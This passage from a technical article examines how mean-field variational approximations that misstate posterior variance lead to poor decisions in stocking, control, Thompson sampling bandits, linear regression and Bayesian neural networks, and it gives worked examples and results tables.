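This is the pinball loss at level 0.95. Adding a little stock lowers the loss by 0.95 per unit with probability $P(z_1>a)$ and raises it by 0.05 per unit otherwise. These expected changes cancel when $P(z_1 \le a) = 0.95$, so the Bayes action is the 95th percentile, which is 1.645 under the exact posterior and $0.436 \times 1.645 = 0.717$ under $q$. A shop that uses $q$ therefore stocks 1,072 units when it should stock 1,164.

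For the cost of this mistake, write $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ for the standard Gaussian density and distribution function. The expected shortage is $S(a) = \varphi(a) - a\,(1-\Phi(a))$, the expected surplus is $a + S(a)$, and the expected loss is therefore $S(a) + 0.05a$. At the two actions this gives

$$\begin{aligned} a = 1.645:&\quad (0.1031 - 1.645\times 0.05) + 0.0822 = 0.103,\\ a = 0.717:&\quad (0.3085 - 0.717\times 0.2367) + 0.0358 = 0.175. \end{aligned}$$

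Under $q$, the expected loss at 0.717 is $0.436 \times 0.103 = 0.045$, so the shop budgets \$4.50 a week for shortages and leftovers. It actually loses \$17.47 a week on average, and with the best order it would lose \$10.31. It runs out in 24 per cent of weeks instead of 5 per cent.

The damage grows as the costs become more lopsided:

| Pinball level | Best action | Action from $q$ | Least expected loss | Expected loss of action from $q$ | Expected loss under $q$ |
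|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.174 |
| 0.75 | 0.674 | 0.294 | 0.318 | 0.343 | 0.139 |
| 0.95 | 1.645 | 0.717 | 0.103 | 0.175 | 0.045 |
| 0.99 | 2.326 | 1.014 | 0.027 | 0.091 | 0.012 |

At level 0.75 the action from $q$ gives a loss 8 per cent higher than the best action does, and at 0.99 the loss is more than three times as high.

### Acting when a probability passes a threshold

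Many decisions have only two options, and then a wrong variance has either no effect or a large one. Suppose taking a precaution incurs a loss of 1, and skipping it incurs a loss of 20 if $z_1$ exceeds 1 and nothing otherwise. The precaution is worthwhile when $P(z_1>1)$ is above $1/20 = 0.05$. The exact probability is $1-\Phi(1) = 0.159$. Under $q$, the value 1 is $1/0.436 = 2.29$ standard deviations from the mean, so the probability is 0.011. An analyst who uses $q$ therefore skips the precaution. The expected loss is then $20 \times 0.159 = 3.17$ instead of 1, a regret of 2.17.

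The decision changes only because the threshold of 0.05 lies between the probability under $q$, 0.011, and the exact probability, 0.159. If going without the precaution cost 5 in the bad case, an analyst using either distribution should skip it, and if it cost 200, either analyst should take it. The range of cost ratios that lead to a wrong decision widens quickly as the event becomes rarer. $P(z_1>2)$ is 0.023 under the exact posterior and about 2 in a million under $q$, so an analyst who trusts $q$ makes the wrong decision for any cost ratio between 44 and roughly 450,000.

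Too little variance can also make an analyst act too soon. Suppose the analyst approves a treatment only when the odds that $z_1>-1$ exceed 20 to 1. The exact odds are 5.3 to 1, but under $q$ they are 91 to 1, so the analyst approves it.

In this example, underestimating the variance does not change the best decision when both kinds of misclassification have a loss of 1. The best choice is then the class with probability above one half, and Plummer shows that choosing the other class has regret $|2\eta-1|$, where $\eta$ is the exact probability of one of the two classes. For a Gaussian with mean 0, $P(z_1>c)$ is above one half exactly when $c$ is negative, whatever the variance. A classifier that always picks the likelier side of a threshold can therefore make every choice correctly even if its probabilities are badly overconfident. The error matters only when somebody uses the probabilities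 for a decision with unequal losses or to decide when to abstain.

### How far a plug-in estimate can be wrong

These calculations rely on exact formulas. For a general function $f$, the mean squared error of the plug-in estimate from $n$ draws is its squared bias plus its simulation variance. Lopez and colleagues bound the error for all functions with values between −1 and 1:

$$\sup_{|f|\le 1} \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(z_i) - \mathbb{E}_{p(z\mid x)}[f(z)]\right)^2\right] \le 4\,\text{TV}^2 + \frac1n.$$

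Here TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $q$ and the exact posterior give to any event. (Lopez and colleagues print $1/(2n)$ as the last term, but a function that equals 1 or −1 with equal probability has variance 1, so the term has to be $1/n$.)

For $z_1$, the total variation distance between $q$ and the exact posterior is 0.38. They differ most on the event $|z_1| < 0.624$, which has probability 0.848 under $q$ and 0.467 under the exact posterior. The squared bias can therefore reach 0.58, while a thousand draws reduce the Monte Carlo variance to 0.001.

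The bound is loose for most decisions because it allows for the worst possible function. The error is 0.148 for the probability that $z_1>1$ and zero for the probability that $z_1>0$. If a loss lies between 0 and $B$, the regret cannot exceed $2B\cdot\text{TV}$. In the precaution example, this limit is 15.2 and the actual regret is 2.17. The bound does not apply to unbounded losses, such as squared error and the pinball loss.

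Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance using the KL divergence in either direction. For $z_1$ the bound is 0.46 from the reverse KL and 0.81 from the forward KL. As Lopez and colleagues point out, minimising either divergence minimises an upper bound on the plug-in error, so the bounds do not help choose between the methods. The choice can still matter a great deal. In the running example, the forward-KL fit has the correct distribution for $z_1$, so its plug-in estimates for functions of $z_1$ alone have no bias.

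### Adequacy for a particular decision

A measure that covers every function will be pessimistic about some of them. Plummer instead defines adequacy for a single loss and a stated tolerance for regret. To measure how far an inadequate $q$ is from adequacy, Plummer finds the distribution $q'$ with the smallest $\text{KL}(q'\,\|\,q)$ that leads to an acceptable action.

For a quantile decision the calculation needs only two probabilities. To make 1.645 the 95th percentile, $q'$ must put 5 per cent of its mass above 1.645, where $q$ puts about 0.008 per cent. The cheapest way is to rescale $q$ separately on each side of that point, which costs

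$$0.95\log\frac{0.95}{0.99992} + 0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.00008} \approx 0.27.$$

The exact posterior for $z_1$ is much further from $q$, at a divergence of 1.30, so the stocking decision requires only about a fifth of the change that would correct the whole distribution.

The same approach gives a safety margin for an action that is already acceptable, which is the smallest change to $q$ that would make it unacceptable. This margin can mislead when $q$ is overconfident. If the decision is to report the mean, moving the action by $h$ requires a KL divergence of at least $h^2/(2v)$, where $v$ is the variance of $q$. This minimum is 5.3 times as large with variance 0.19 as with variance 1, so underestimating the variance makes the decision look more robust.

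Close to the best action $a^*$, the regret of a smooth problem is approximately quadratic:

$$\text{regret}(a^*+h) \approx \tfrac12 h^\top G h,$$

where $G$, the regret Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the exact expected loss at $a^*$. It shows which errors in the action are expensive. For pinball loss, $G$ is the posterior density at the quantile, 0.103 in the stocking example. The action from $q$ is too low by 0.928, so the approximation gives $\tfrac12 \times 0.103 \times 0.928^2 = 0.044$, while the true regret is 0.072. The density rises towards the centre, and an error of nearly one standard deviation is too large for a local formula.

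Plummer also asks which errors a restricted family can correct. In one example, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are independent standard Gaussian variables, and the decision is to report the second moments $\mathbb{E}[\theta_1^2]$ and $\mathbb{E}[\theta_2^2]$ and the cross moment $\sqrt2\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_1\theta_2]$. The loss is squared error, with weight 1 on the second moments and $\omega$ on the cross moment. Introducing a small correlation that moves the cross moment by $h$ has a KL divergence of about $h^2/4$, so a change with KL divergence $\rho$ can move the cross moment by $2\sqrt\rho$. A mean-field Gaussian with mean 0 cannot represent this change, because its cross moment is always zero, and the resulting regret can be $4\omega\rho$. For $\rho = 0.05$, that is 0.2 if $\omega=1$ and 0.02 if $\omega=0.1$. An analyst who tolerates a regret of up to 0.1 can therefore use the mean-field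 family when $\omega=0.1$ but not when $\omega=1$.

For another decision, the same mean-field family can reach the right action, but only with a larger change to $q$ than would otherwise be needed. Suppose the analyst must report the mean of $\theta_1\theta_2 + \alpha(\theta_1^2-1)$. A mean-field $q$ cannot produce a correlation, but it can change the variance of $\theta_1$ until the reported mean is correct. For small changes, Plummer finds that this requires $1 + 1/(2\alpha^2)$ times as much KL divergence as the most efficient change to $q$, or twice as much when $\alpha = 1/\sqrt2$. In the running example with this $\alpha$, the correct report is 0.9, and a mean-field $q$ would need a variance of 2.27 for $z_1$ to produce it. That $q$ would give wrong answers to almost any other question about $z_1$.

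A lower divergence does not always lead to better decisions, even between approximations of the same posterior. Plummer takes four Gaussian unknowns with variance 1, where the first two have correlation 0.70 and the other two have correlation 0.35, and compares approximations that keep one correlation or neither. For each pair, the decision is to report the mean of half the squared sum, under squared error. The exact answers are 1.70 and 1.35. Plummer fixes all variances at 1. In the last row of the table, which is calculated from the formulas for the mean-field optimum, the variances instead minimize the reverse KL.

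| Approximation | Reverse KL | Regret for the 0.70 pair | Regret for the 0.35 pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the 0.70 correlation | 0.07 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Keeps only the 0.35 correlation | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Independent, variances fixed at 1 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Independent, variances chosen by reverse KL | 0.40 | 1.42 | 0.22 |

Optimising the variances of the independent approximation lowers its divergence from 0.70 to 0.40 but nearly triples its regret for the strongly correlated pair. Minimising the reverse KL shrinks the variances in that pair to 0.51, so the report falls from 1.00 to 0.51, further from the correct value of 1.70.

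In experiments with predictive models, the ranking of methods also depends on the task. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, benchmarked fourteen methods for estimating a model's uncertainty on data sets where several people had labelled each input. Some methods ranked first on one task, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs, and last on another, such as finding the inputs where a better-informed predictor would do much better. They conclude that researchers should state the decision an uncertainty estimate is meant to support.

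### Control with correlated unknowns

Correlations matter especially in control problems, where an action can make one unknown offset another. In *Failure Modes of Variational Inference for Decision Making*, Riquelme, Johnson and Hoffman (2018) study models used as simulators for choosing actions. They show that mean-field inference can lead to poor decisions in basic control problems with quadratic costs because it ignores relevant correlations between latent variables. They then extend the examples to a nonlinear problem with asymmetric costs, where the regret is even larger.

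The running example is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose a controller chooses $a$ to bring $z_1 + az_2$ as close to zero as possible, under squared error. The exact expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[(z_1+az_2)^2] = 1 + 1.8a + a^2,$$

which is smallest at $a=-0.9$, where it equals 0.19. Because $z_1$ and $z_2$ tend to move together, subtracting most of $z_2$ cancels most of $z_1$. Under $q$ the unknowns are independent and the expected loss is $0.19(1+a^2)$, so the best choice appears to be $a=0$. The controller does nothing and suffers a loss of 1, a regret of 0.81.

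Under $q$, the expected loss of doing nothing is 0.19, the same loss the best action would have achieved, so a controller who compared the two would see no sign of a problem. If $q$ had the correct variances of 1 but $z_1$ and $z_2$ were still independent under it, the forecast would be correct but the action would still be $a=0$. If the coefficient of $a$ were a known number instead of $z_2$, the action would depend only on the mean of $z_1$, and $q$ would give the correct action.

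An asymmetric loss adds a second error. Suppose the controller also holds a reserve $b$, and the loss is 0.95 for each unit by which $z_1+az_2$ exceeds the reserve and 0.05 for each unit of reserve left over. The best policy is $a=-0.9$ and $b=0.717$, with an expected loss of 0.045. With $q$, the controller chooses the same reserve but sets $a$ to 0, and the expected loss is 0.175. The regret is 0.130, compared with 0.072 in the stocking problem, which had no second variable to offset the first.

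### Thompson sampling with approximate posteriors

When an analyst's decisions determine which data are collected next, underestimating the posterior variance can also keep the analyst from collecting the data that would correct the estimate.

The standard setting is the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and observes a random reward from it. In each round, Thompson sampling draws one set of mean rewards from the posterior and chooses the arm that is best in that draw, so it chooses each arm with the posterior probability that it is best. Cumulative regret is the total reward lost by not always choosing the arm that is truly best. It should grow more slowly than the number of rounds, because if it grows linearly, the average loss per round never falls to zero.

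Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, give an example with two arms whose mean rewards are 0.6 and 0.5. The prior favours the worse arm, with means of 0.1 and 0.9 and standard deviations of 0.5. In 1,000 simulations of 100 rounds, they compared exact Thompson sampling with a version that multiplies every posterior standard deviation by 0.3. The narrowed version mostly chose the worse arm and had higher cumulative regret.

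This happens because the narrowed version rarely tries the better arm. In the first round, exact sampling tries it with probability 0.13, and the narrowed version with probability about 1 in 12,000. Suppose the learner keeps choosing the worse arm until its mean of 0.5 is well known. Exact sampling then tries the better arm in 21 per cent of rounds, so it waits about five rounds on average. The narrowed version tries it in 0.4 per cent of rounds and waits about 260, far longer than the simulation. With the running example's standard deviation ratio of 0.436, the wait would be about 30 rounds. A constant reduction in variance delays learning here but does not prevent it.

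(A mean-field Gaussian would in fact be exact in this example, because the posteriors of the two arms are independent. Phan and colleagues impose the narrowing by hand.)

To find out when an approximation can prevent learning altogether, they measure its error with the $\alpha$-divergence,

$$D_\alpha(p,q) = \frac{1-\int p(z)^\alpha q(z)^{1-\alpha}\,dz}{\alpha(1-\alpha)},$$

which tends to the reverse KL as $\alpha\to0$ and to the forward KL as $\alpha\to1$. They prove that linear regret is possible in two situations, even if the divergence stays below a constant in every round:

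- **Too little exploration, for any $\alpha<1$.** Let the mean of arm 2 be independent, under the prior, of the difference between the two means. Choosing arm 2 then teaches the learner nothing about which arm is better. If $q$ leaves out every possibility in which arm 1 is better, the learner chooses arm 2 forever. The reverse KL stays at $-\log P(\text{arm 2 is better})$, which is only 0.105 if the prior probability is 0.9.
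- **Too much exploration, for any $\alpha>0$.** The approximation can keep moving a little probability towards the worse arm, however certain the exact posterior becomes. Choosing that arm in at least 10 per cent of rounds is compatible with a forward KL of at most 0.105.

A bounded reverse KL rules out the second failure once the exact posterior identifies the best arm with near certainty, because misplaced mass then increases the divergence sharply. The first failure can still occur. These results describe the worst approximation that satisfies the bound, and Phan and colleagues stress that low regret remains possible.

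For $\alpha \le 0$, which includes the reverse KL, they also prove that a small amount of random exploration restores sublinear regret. The learner picks an arm at random with a probability, such as $1/t$ in round $t$, that falls to zero slowly enough for the expected number of random choices to grow without limit. The learner then tries every arm infinitely often, so the exact posterior concentrates on the best arm, and a $q$ with bounded reverse KL must do the same. The theorem requires regularity conditions on the rewards and the prior, but the bound on the divergence can be large.

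They tested this remedy on 50 arms with correlated prior means, over 3,000 rounds, using the mean-field Gaussian whose variances are the reciprocals of the posterior precisions. (Their text refers to the forward KL, but their formula is the reverse-KL solution.) Exploring at random with probability $50/t$ (about 255 random choices in total) lowered the cumulative regret. This is a severe test of mean-field inference because their randomly generated prior covariance matrix is close to singular. By a rough calculation, the mean-field variances start at around half a per cent of the exact ones.

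Another comparison separates the effect of poor choices from that of poor data. When the mean-field learner chose arms using a posterior built from exact Thompson sampling's data, its regret fell considerably. When exact Thompson sampling used the data that the mean-field learner had collected, it did about as badly as the mean-field learner. Much of the harm therefore came from the data, and better inference at the end would not have undone it.

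#### Later results

Later work looked for conditions under which approximate Thompson sampling keeps its guarantees. *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2022) assumed bounds on two $\alpha$-divergences, where Phan and colleagues had bounded only one, and obtained the optimal regret rate for a related algorithm that ranks arms by posterior quantiles. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024), in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, extended the approach to rewards that are linear in $d$ features. They show that Thompson sampling keeps its usual regret bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, if one divergence with $\alpha>1$ and another with $\alpha<0$ both stay bounded. They again construct cases where regret grows linearly when only one is bounded.

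The mean-field fit in the running example satisfies this condition, for example with $\alpha=1.05$ and $\alpha=-0.5$. So a variance that is too small by a fixed factor need not change the rate, provided the posterior correlations do not approach 1 as data accumulate. However, the proof also needs a lower bound on the probability that a draw lands at least one standard deviation of the exact posterior above the mean. For $z_1$ this probability is 0.159 under the exact posterior and 0.011 under $q$, but the general bound guarantees only about $3\times10^{-7}$, even with the most favourable $\alpha$. The regret bound includes the reciprocal of this guaranteed probability as a factor, which makes it far too weak to be useful over any realistic number of rounds.

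In Huang and colleagues' simulations, with 5 to 20 features and up to 1,000 rounds, using the mean-field variance formula, which inverts only the diagonal of the precision matrix, worked about as well as exact inference. But the features pointed in random directions, so the posterior correlations were probably much weaker than in the 50-arm experiment.

In *VITS*, Clavier, Huix and Durmus (2023) analyse a version of Thompson sampling that fits a Gaussian by variational inference in each round. They prove that its regret in linear problems has the same order as that of exact Thompson sampling. When the noise and prior are Gaussian, the posterior in a linear problem is also Gaussian, so a full-covariance family can represent it exactly. The result therefore does not show that mean-field fits would achieve the same regret.

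Standard proofs for Thompson sampling with a fixed true parameter require more variance than even the exact posterior has. According to *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2026), these proofs inflate the posterior variance because draws that are optimistic about the best arm otherwise become too rare as the dimension $d$ grows. Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues obtain the inflation by raising the likelihood to a power proportional to $1/d$, which multiplies the variance by about $d$ when the data dominate the prior. The proofs need this inflation for worst-case guarantees. Huang and colleagues note that exact Thompson sampling already achieves the optimal rate when regret is averaged over the prior. A mean-field approximation reduces the variance instead. With ten parameters and a correlation of 0.9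 between every pair, the proofs require about ten times the exact variance, while the mean-field fit has 0.11 times the exact variance.

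## Predictive densities that are too narrow in some directions and too wide in others

Most of the decisions so far depended on $z_1$ alone. A prediction usually depends on several unknowns at once, and although $q$ has too little variance for each unknown separately, it has too much for some combinations of them. In the running example, the variance of $c_1z_1+c_2z_2$ is

$$\underbrace{c_1^2+c_2^2+1.8\,c_1c_2}_{\text{exact posterior}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{0.19\,(c_1^2+c_2^2)}_{q}.$$

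The sum $z_1+z_2$ and the difference $z_1-z_2$ both have variance 0.38 under $q$. Their true variances are 3.8 and 0.2, so $q$ is too narrow for the sum and too wide for the difference.

For $z_1-az_2$, $q$ has too much variance when $a$ is between 0.63 and 1.60, and too little for every other value of $a$. The directions with too much variance make up only about a seventh of the plane's directions, but they include the best action in the control problem above. That action's expected loss is 0.34 under $q$ but actually 0.19, so it looks worse than doing nothing.

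### How observation noise hides the error

A new observation has its own noise, which is the same whichever posterior the analyst uses. The table shows the effect of adding noise with variance 4 to the sum and to the difference. The last column is the probability, under the exact posterior, that the quantity falls inside the central 95 per cent interval from $q$.

| Quantity | Exact standard deviation | Standard deviation under $q$ | Coverage of the 95% interval from $q$ |
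|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1+z_2$ | 1.95 | 0.62 | 46% |
| $z_1+z_2$ plus noise | 2.79 | 2.09 | 86% |
| $z_1-z_2$ | 0.45 | 0.62 | 99% |
| $z_1-z_2$ plus noise | 2.05 | 2.09 | 95% |

The standard deviation of the sum under $q$ is less than a third of its value under the exact posterior without noise, and three quarters of it with noise. Held-out log-likelihood estimates the expected log density of a new value. This expected log density is lower under $q$ than under the exact posterior, by 3.35 without noise but only 0.10 with noise.

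The relative error is larger in the tails. The noisy sum exceeds 6 with probability 1.6 per cent under the exact posterior and 0.2 per cent under $q$, so an analyst who has to guard against that event still underestimates its probability by a factor of nearly eight.

Noise also no longer masks the error when a decision depends on many observations that share the same unknowns. The average of 100 noisy measurements of the same $z_1+z_2$ has a noise variance of only 0.04, so the predictive standard deviation of the average is 1.96 under the exact posterior and 0.65 under $q$. Checking predictions one at a time may not reveal such a problem. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) illustrates this with two people predicting the tosses of a coin. One believes that each toss independently lands heads with probability 2/3. The other believes that the coin either always lands heads, with probability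 2/3, or always lands tails, with probability 1/3. Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on any single toss, but the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second gives it 1/3.

### Linear regression

Which combinations does $q$ get wrong in which direction? Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, answer this for Bayesian linear regression, where the output is

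$$y=\theta^\top x+\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad \theta\sim N(0,\alpha^{-1}I).$$

There are $P$ unknown coefficients $\theta$, and the input $x$ determines which combination of them matters. They assume that the noise is Gaussian with a known variance and that the prior is spherical, meaning that the coefficients are independent with equal variances. The exact posterior is then Gaussian. Its covariance is

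$$\Sigma=\left(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X+\alpha I\right)^{-1},$$

where the rows of $X$ are the $N$ training inputs. A mean-field Gaussian has the right mean, so its predictions differ from the exact ones only in their variance. Leaving out the noise, that variance is $x^\top\Sigma x$ under the exact posterior and $x^\top\Psi x$ under $q$, where $\Psi$ is the diagonal covariance matrix of $q$.

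The running example is a regression of this kind, with a prior variance of 1.9, a noise variance of 0.211 and one training input, $(1,-1)$. A new prediction at $(1,-1)$ depends on the difference between the two parameters, about which $q$ is underconfident. A prediction at $(1,1)$ depends on their sum, which the training data contain no information about.

Odgers and colleagues start from the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, which are perpendicular directions along which the posterior is uncorrelated. The eigenvalue $\delta_k$ is the posterior variance along the $k$th eigenvector $v_k$. In the running example these variances are 1.9 along the sum and 0.1 along the difference. (They are half of 3.8 and 0.2 because eigenvectors have length 1.) The variance of each coefficient under the exact posterior is a weighted arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues, while its variance under $q$ is a harmonic mean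 with the same weights:

$$\Sigma_{pp}=\sum_k w_{pk}\,\delta_k,\qquad \Psi_{pp}=\left(\sum_k \frac{w_{pk}}{\delta_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

Here both weights are one half, which gives $\tfrac12(1.9+0.1)=1$ for the exact posterior and $1/(0.263+5)=0.19$ for $q$. A harmonic mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, which explains the shrinkage derived earlier, but it is also never below the smallest number being averaged. Every variance under $q$ is therefore at least the smallest eigenvalue of the exact posterior covariance, so $q$ cannot understate the variance in the direction where the exact posterior is narrowest. With a spherical prior, this direction is the first principal component of the training inputs, along which they vary most.

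The errors in different directions are also tied together. Since $q$ matches the diagonal of the precision matrix, $\text{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Psi)$ is always equal to $P$. Working out the same trace along the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ gives

$$\frac1P\sum_{k=1}^P\frac{v_k^\top\Psi v_k}{v_k^\top\Sigma v_k}=1.$$

In the running example, the ratios are 0.1 for the sum and 1.9 for the difference, which average 1. Odgers and colleagues label this result "Calibrated MFVI" (mean-field variational inference), but neither of the two predictions is calibrated. The result also puts only a weak limit on how far individual ratios can be from 1. An overconfident direction can be at most 1 below, because a ratio cannot be negative, but a single underconfident direction can have a ratio of almost $P$.

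### Predictions at the training inputs

Their main theorem concerns predictions at inputs that resemble the training data. For any covariance matrix $A$, the average of $x^\top Ax$ over the training inputs is $\text{tr}(X^\top XA)/N$. Substituting $X^\top X=\sigma^2(\Sigma^{-1}-\alpha I)$ turns this into

$$\frac1N\sum_n x_n^\top A x_n=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[\text{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}A)-\alpha\,\text{tr}(A)\right].$$

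The first trace is $P$ whether $A$ is $\Sigma$ or $\Psi$, so it cancels when one average is subtracted from the other:

$$\frac1N\sum_n x_n^\top(\Psi-\Sigma)\,x_n=\frac{\sigma^2\alpha}{N}\left[\text{tr}(\Sigma)-\text{tr}(\Psi)\right].$$

The right-hand side is never negative, because $q$ underestimates the variance of each coefficient. Mean-field predictions are therefore too wide on average at the training inputs, by an amount proportional to the total variance that $q$ is missing. In the running example, the formula gives $0.211\times0.526\times(2-0.38)=0.18$, the gap between 0.38 and 0.20.

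When test inputs are equally likely to come from any direction, $q$ underestimates the predictive variance on average, as usual. The average predictive variance is proportional to the trace of the covariance matrix, which is 2 for the exact posterior and 0.38 for $q$.

The outputs $y$ appear in neither covariance matrix, so the comparison between $q$ and the exact posterior holds even if the regression model is wrong. The same algebra works when the prior variances differ, as long as the coefficients are independent under the prior. But a correlated prior can reverse the result. For example, if an analyst took the running example's posterior as a prior and added one very noisy observation at $(1,1)$, $q$ would be far too narrow at that training input.

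The size of the effect depends on how much of the posterior still comes from the prior. As a fraction of the exact average, the excess variance is

$$\frac{\alpha\,[\text{tr}(\Sigma)-\text{tr}(\Psi)]}{P-\alpha\,\text{tr}(\Sigma)},$$

or 90 per cent in the running example. If the data are informative in every direction, both traces become small and the fraction goes to zero. It stays large when the training inputs vary in a few directions and leave the rest of the coefficient space untouched.

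### Many coefficients and one informative direction

Odgers and colleagues push this to an extreme. All their training inputs are multiples of $(1,1,\dots,1)$, so the data inform a single direction. The exact posterior has a small variance $\delta$ in that direction and keeps the prior variance $1/\alpha$ in the other $P-1$, and each coefficient has variance

$$\Psi_{pp}=\left(\frac{1}{P\delta}+\frac{(P-1)\,\alpha}{P}\right)^{-1}$$

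under $q$. The next table takes $\delta=0.1$ and a prior variance of 1.9, as in the running example, and increases the number of coefficients. (The running example's input was $(1,-1)$, but flipping the sign of one coefficient changes none of the variances.)

| Coefficients | Variance under $q$ | Ratio to exact variance, data direction | Ratio to exact variance, other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
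| 2 | 0.19 | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 6.8 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 1.61 | 16.1 | 0.85 |
| 1,024 | 1.87 | 18.7 | 0.98 |

With 1,024 coefficients, $q$ has nearly the prior variance in every direction, although the exact posterior variance in the data direction is a nineteenth of the prior variance. This happens because each coefficient's variance under $q$ is a harmonic mean of the exact posterior variances over all the directions, and the data are informative about only one direction.

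Odgers and colleagues prove that the predictive variance under $q$ tends to the prior's as $P$ grows. Their proof keeps $\delta$ fixed, so each input coordinate must shrink as $P$ grows. If the coordinates kept their size, the variance of each coefficient under $q$ would not depend on $P$. The ratio would still grow, because the exact variance in the data direction would keep falling, but $q$ would not approach the prior.

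In the simulations, the predictive density from $q$ was close to the exact one with 2 coefficients, but nearly indistinguishable from the prior's with 1,024. On test inputs from the training direction, averaged over 10,000 repetitions, predictions from $q$ with 1,024 coefficients were far worse than predictions from the single most probable value of $\theta$, which leave out parameter uncertainty altogether.

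Something similar happens when a linear model fits a curve as a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions. Odgers and colleagues fitted the same data with 16 such functions and with 1,024. The exact predictive densities hardly changed, but those from $q$ were about right with 16 functions and much too wide with 1,024.

### Cooling and warming the posterior

These results offer an explanation for the cold posterior effect, the repeated finding that Bayesian neural networks predict better when their posterior is artificially sharpened. A posterior at temperature $T$ is

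$$p_T(\theta\mid\text{data})\propto\left[p(\text{data}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\right]^{1/T}.$$

It is cold if $T<1$ and warm if $T>1$. In the linear model, fitting a mean-field $q$ to $p_T$ leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies every variance by $T$. (Variational methods for neural networks more often raise only the likelihood to a power, which moves the mean as well.)

The temperature that corrects a prediction is therefore the exact variance divided by the variance under $q$. In the running example, this is 0.53 for the difference and 10 for the sum. Cooling to 0.53 makes predictions of the difference exact but lowers the variance of the sum from 0.38 to 0.2, when it should be 3.8. No single temperature corrects both predictions, because cooling helps near the training data, where $q$ is too wide, and warming helps in directions where $q$ is too narrow.

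Odgers and colleagues' simulations follow this pattern. For test inputs in the training direction, the best temperature was below 1, and it was much lower with 1,024 coefficients than with 2. For inputs perpendicular to the training data, the best temperature was above 1 with 2 coefficients but about 1 with 1,024. In the table above, $q$ already has 98 per cent of the right variance in each perpendicular direction, which may explain the last result.

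They also tested regression data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection of common benchmarks. They sorted each data set by one feature, set part aside as out-of-distribution test data, and split the rest randomly into training and ordinary test data. With 500 basis functions, they could calculate both the exact posterior and $q$, and over 15 splits they found the temperature at which the two predictive densities were closest. This temperature was below 1 for the training and ordinary test inputs, on every data set and by every measure of distance they tried. It was always higher for the out-of-distribution inputs than for the ordinary ones, and often above 1.

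These experiments measure distance from the exact posterior under the fitted model. They show that cooling can compensate for a mean-field approximation, but cooling may also help for other reasons. Different researchers have attributed its benefits to unsuitable priors, likelihoods that ignore how people selected and labelled the images, and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the same images).

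Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, separate some of these explanations. They trained image classifiers on three standard data sets, without augmentation, using four families of prior and temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. The prior family made little difference, but the inference method made a large one. The cold posterior effect was pronounced for both mean-field methods and weaker for methods that train several networks and push them apart. This fits the explanation based on mean-field inference, although the exact posterior cannot be computed for such networks, so nobody could check the predictive variance directly. Cooling did not fix the mean-field methods, which had the weakest overall results even at their best temperatures.

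### Neural networks between and near the data

The earlier evidence on neural networks includes both kinds of error. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted a small network to points from a noisy sine wave, with inputs in two clusters separated by a gap. The reference method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, gave narrow error bars at the clusters and much wider ones in the gap. The mean-field network's error bars were about the same size in both places.

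Part of the reason is a simple formula. Take a network with one hidden layer, fixed input weights and independent output weights $W_i$. The variance of its output is

$$\text{Var}[f(x)]=\sum_i\text{Var}(W_i)\,\phi(a_i(x))^2+\text{Var}(b),$$

where $\phi(a_i(x))$ is the output of hidden unit $i$ and $b$ is a constant offset. For the common ReLU unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, each squared term is a convex function of $x$, and so is their sum. A convex function cannot be higher between two points than at both of them, so this network cannot be more uncertain in a gap than at the data on either side. With correlated weights, covariance terms enter the formula. They can cancel the variance at the data and leave it large in the gap, much as the correlation in the running example makes the difference nearly certain and the sum uncertain.

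To see whether this matters on real data, Foong and colleagues compared mean-field inference with a linearised Laplace approximation on nine UCI data sets. The Laplace method fits a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix around the most probable weights and replaces the network with its tangent at that point. They tested both methods on random test points and, separately, on the middle third of the data along one input at a time, which they held out from training. The table gives the average log-likelihood per test point for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, on the two data sets where mean-field inference failed badly.

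| Data set and test | Mean-field | Linearised Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, random test points | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Energy, middle third | −100 | −6.5 |
| Naval, random test points | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Naval, middle third | −385 | −15.7 |

The random test showed almost no sign of the collapse. But on the other seven data sets, the two methods performed about equally well even in the gaps. Because these scores penalise a wrong mean as well as a small variance, missing variance can't explain the whole collapse; a score of −385 requires both a poor extrapolation and too much confidence in it.

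The formula above covers only one hidden layer, so deeper networks might avoid the problem. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) proves that sufficiently wide networks with more layers can represent any predictive mean and standard deviation with a mean-field $q$. In its experiments, though, mean-field inference still tended to underestimate the uncertainty between clusters. *Liberty or Depth* (2020) gives a more favourable account of deep mean-field networks, with an example of 100 units per layer in which the uncertainty in the gap grows as layers are added. The papers disagree mostly about what happens in practice, because even if the family contains a good $q$, maximising the ELBO may not select it.

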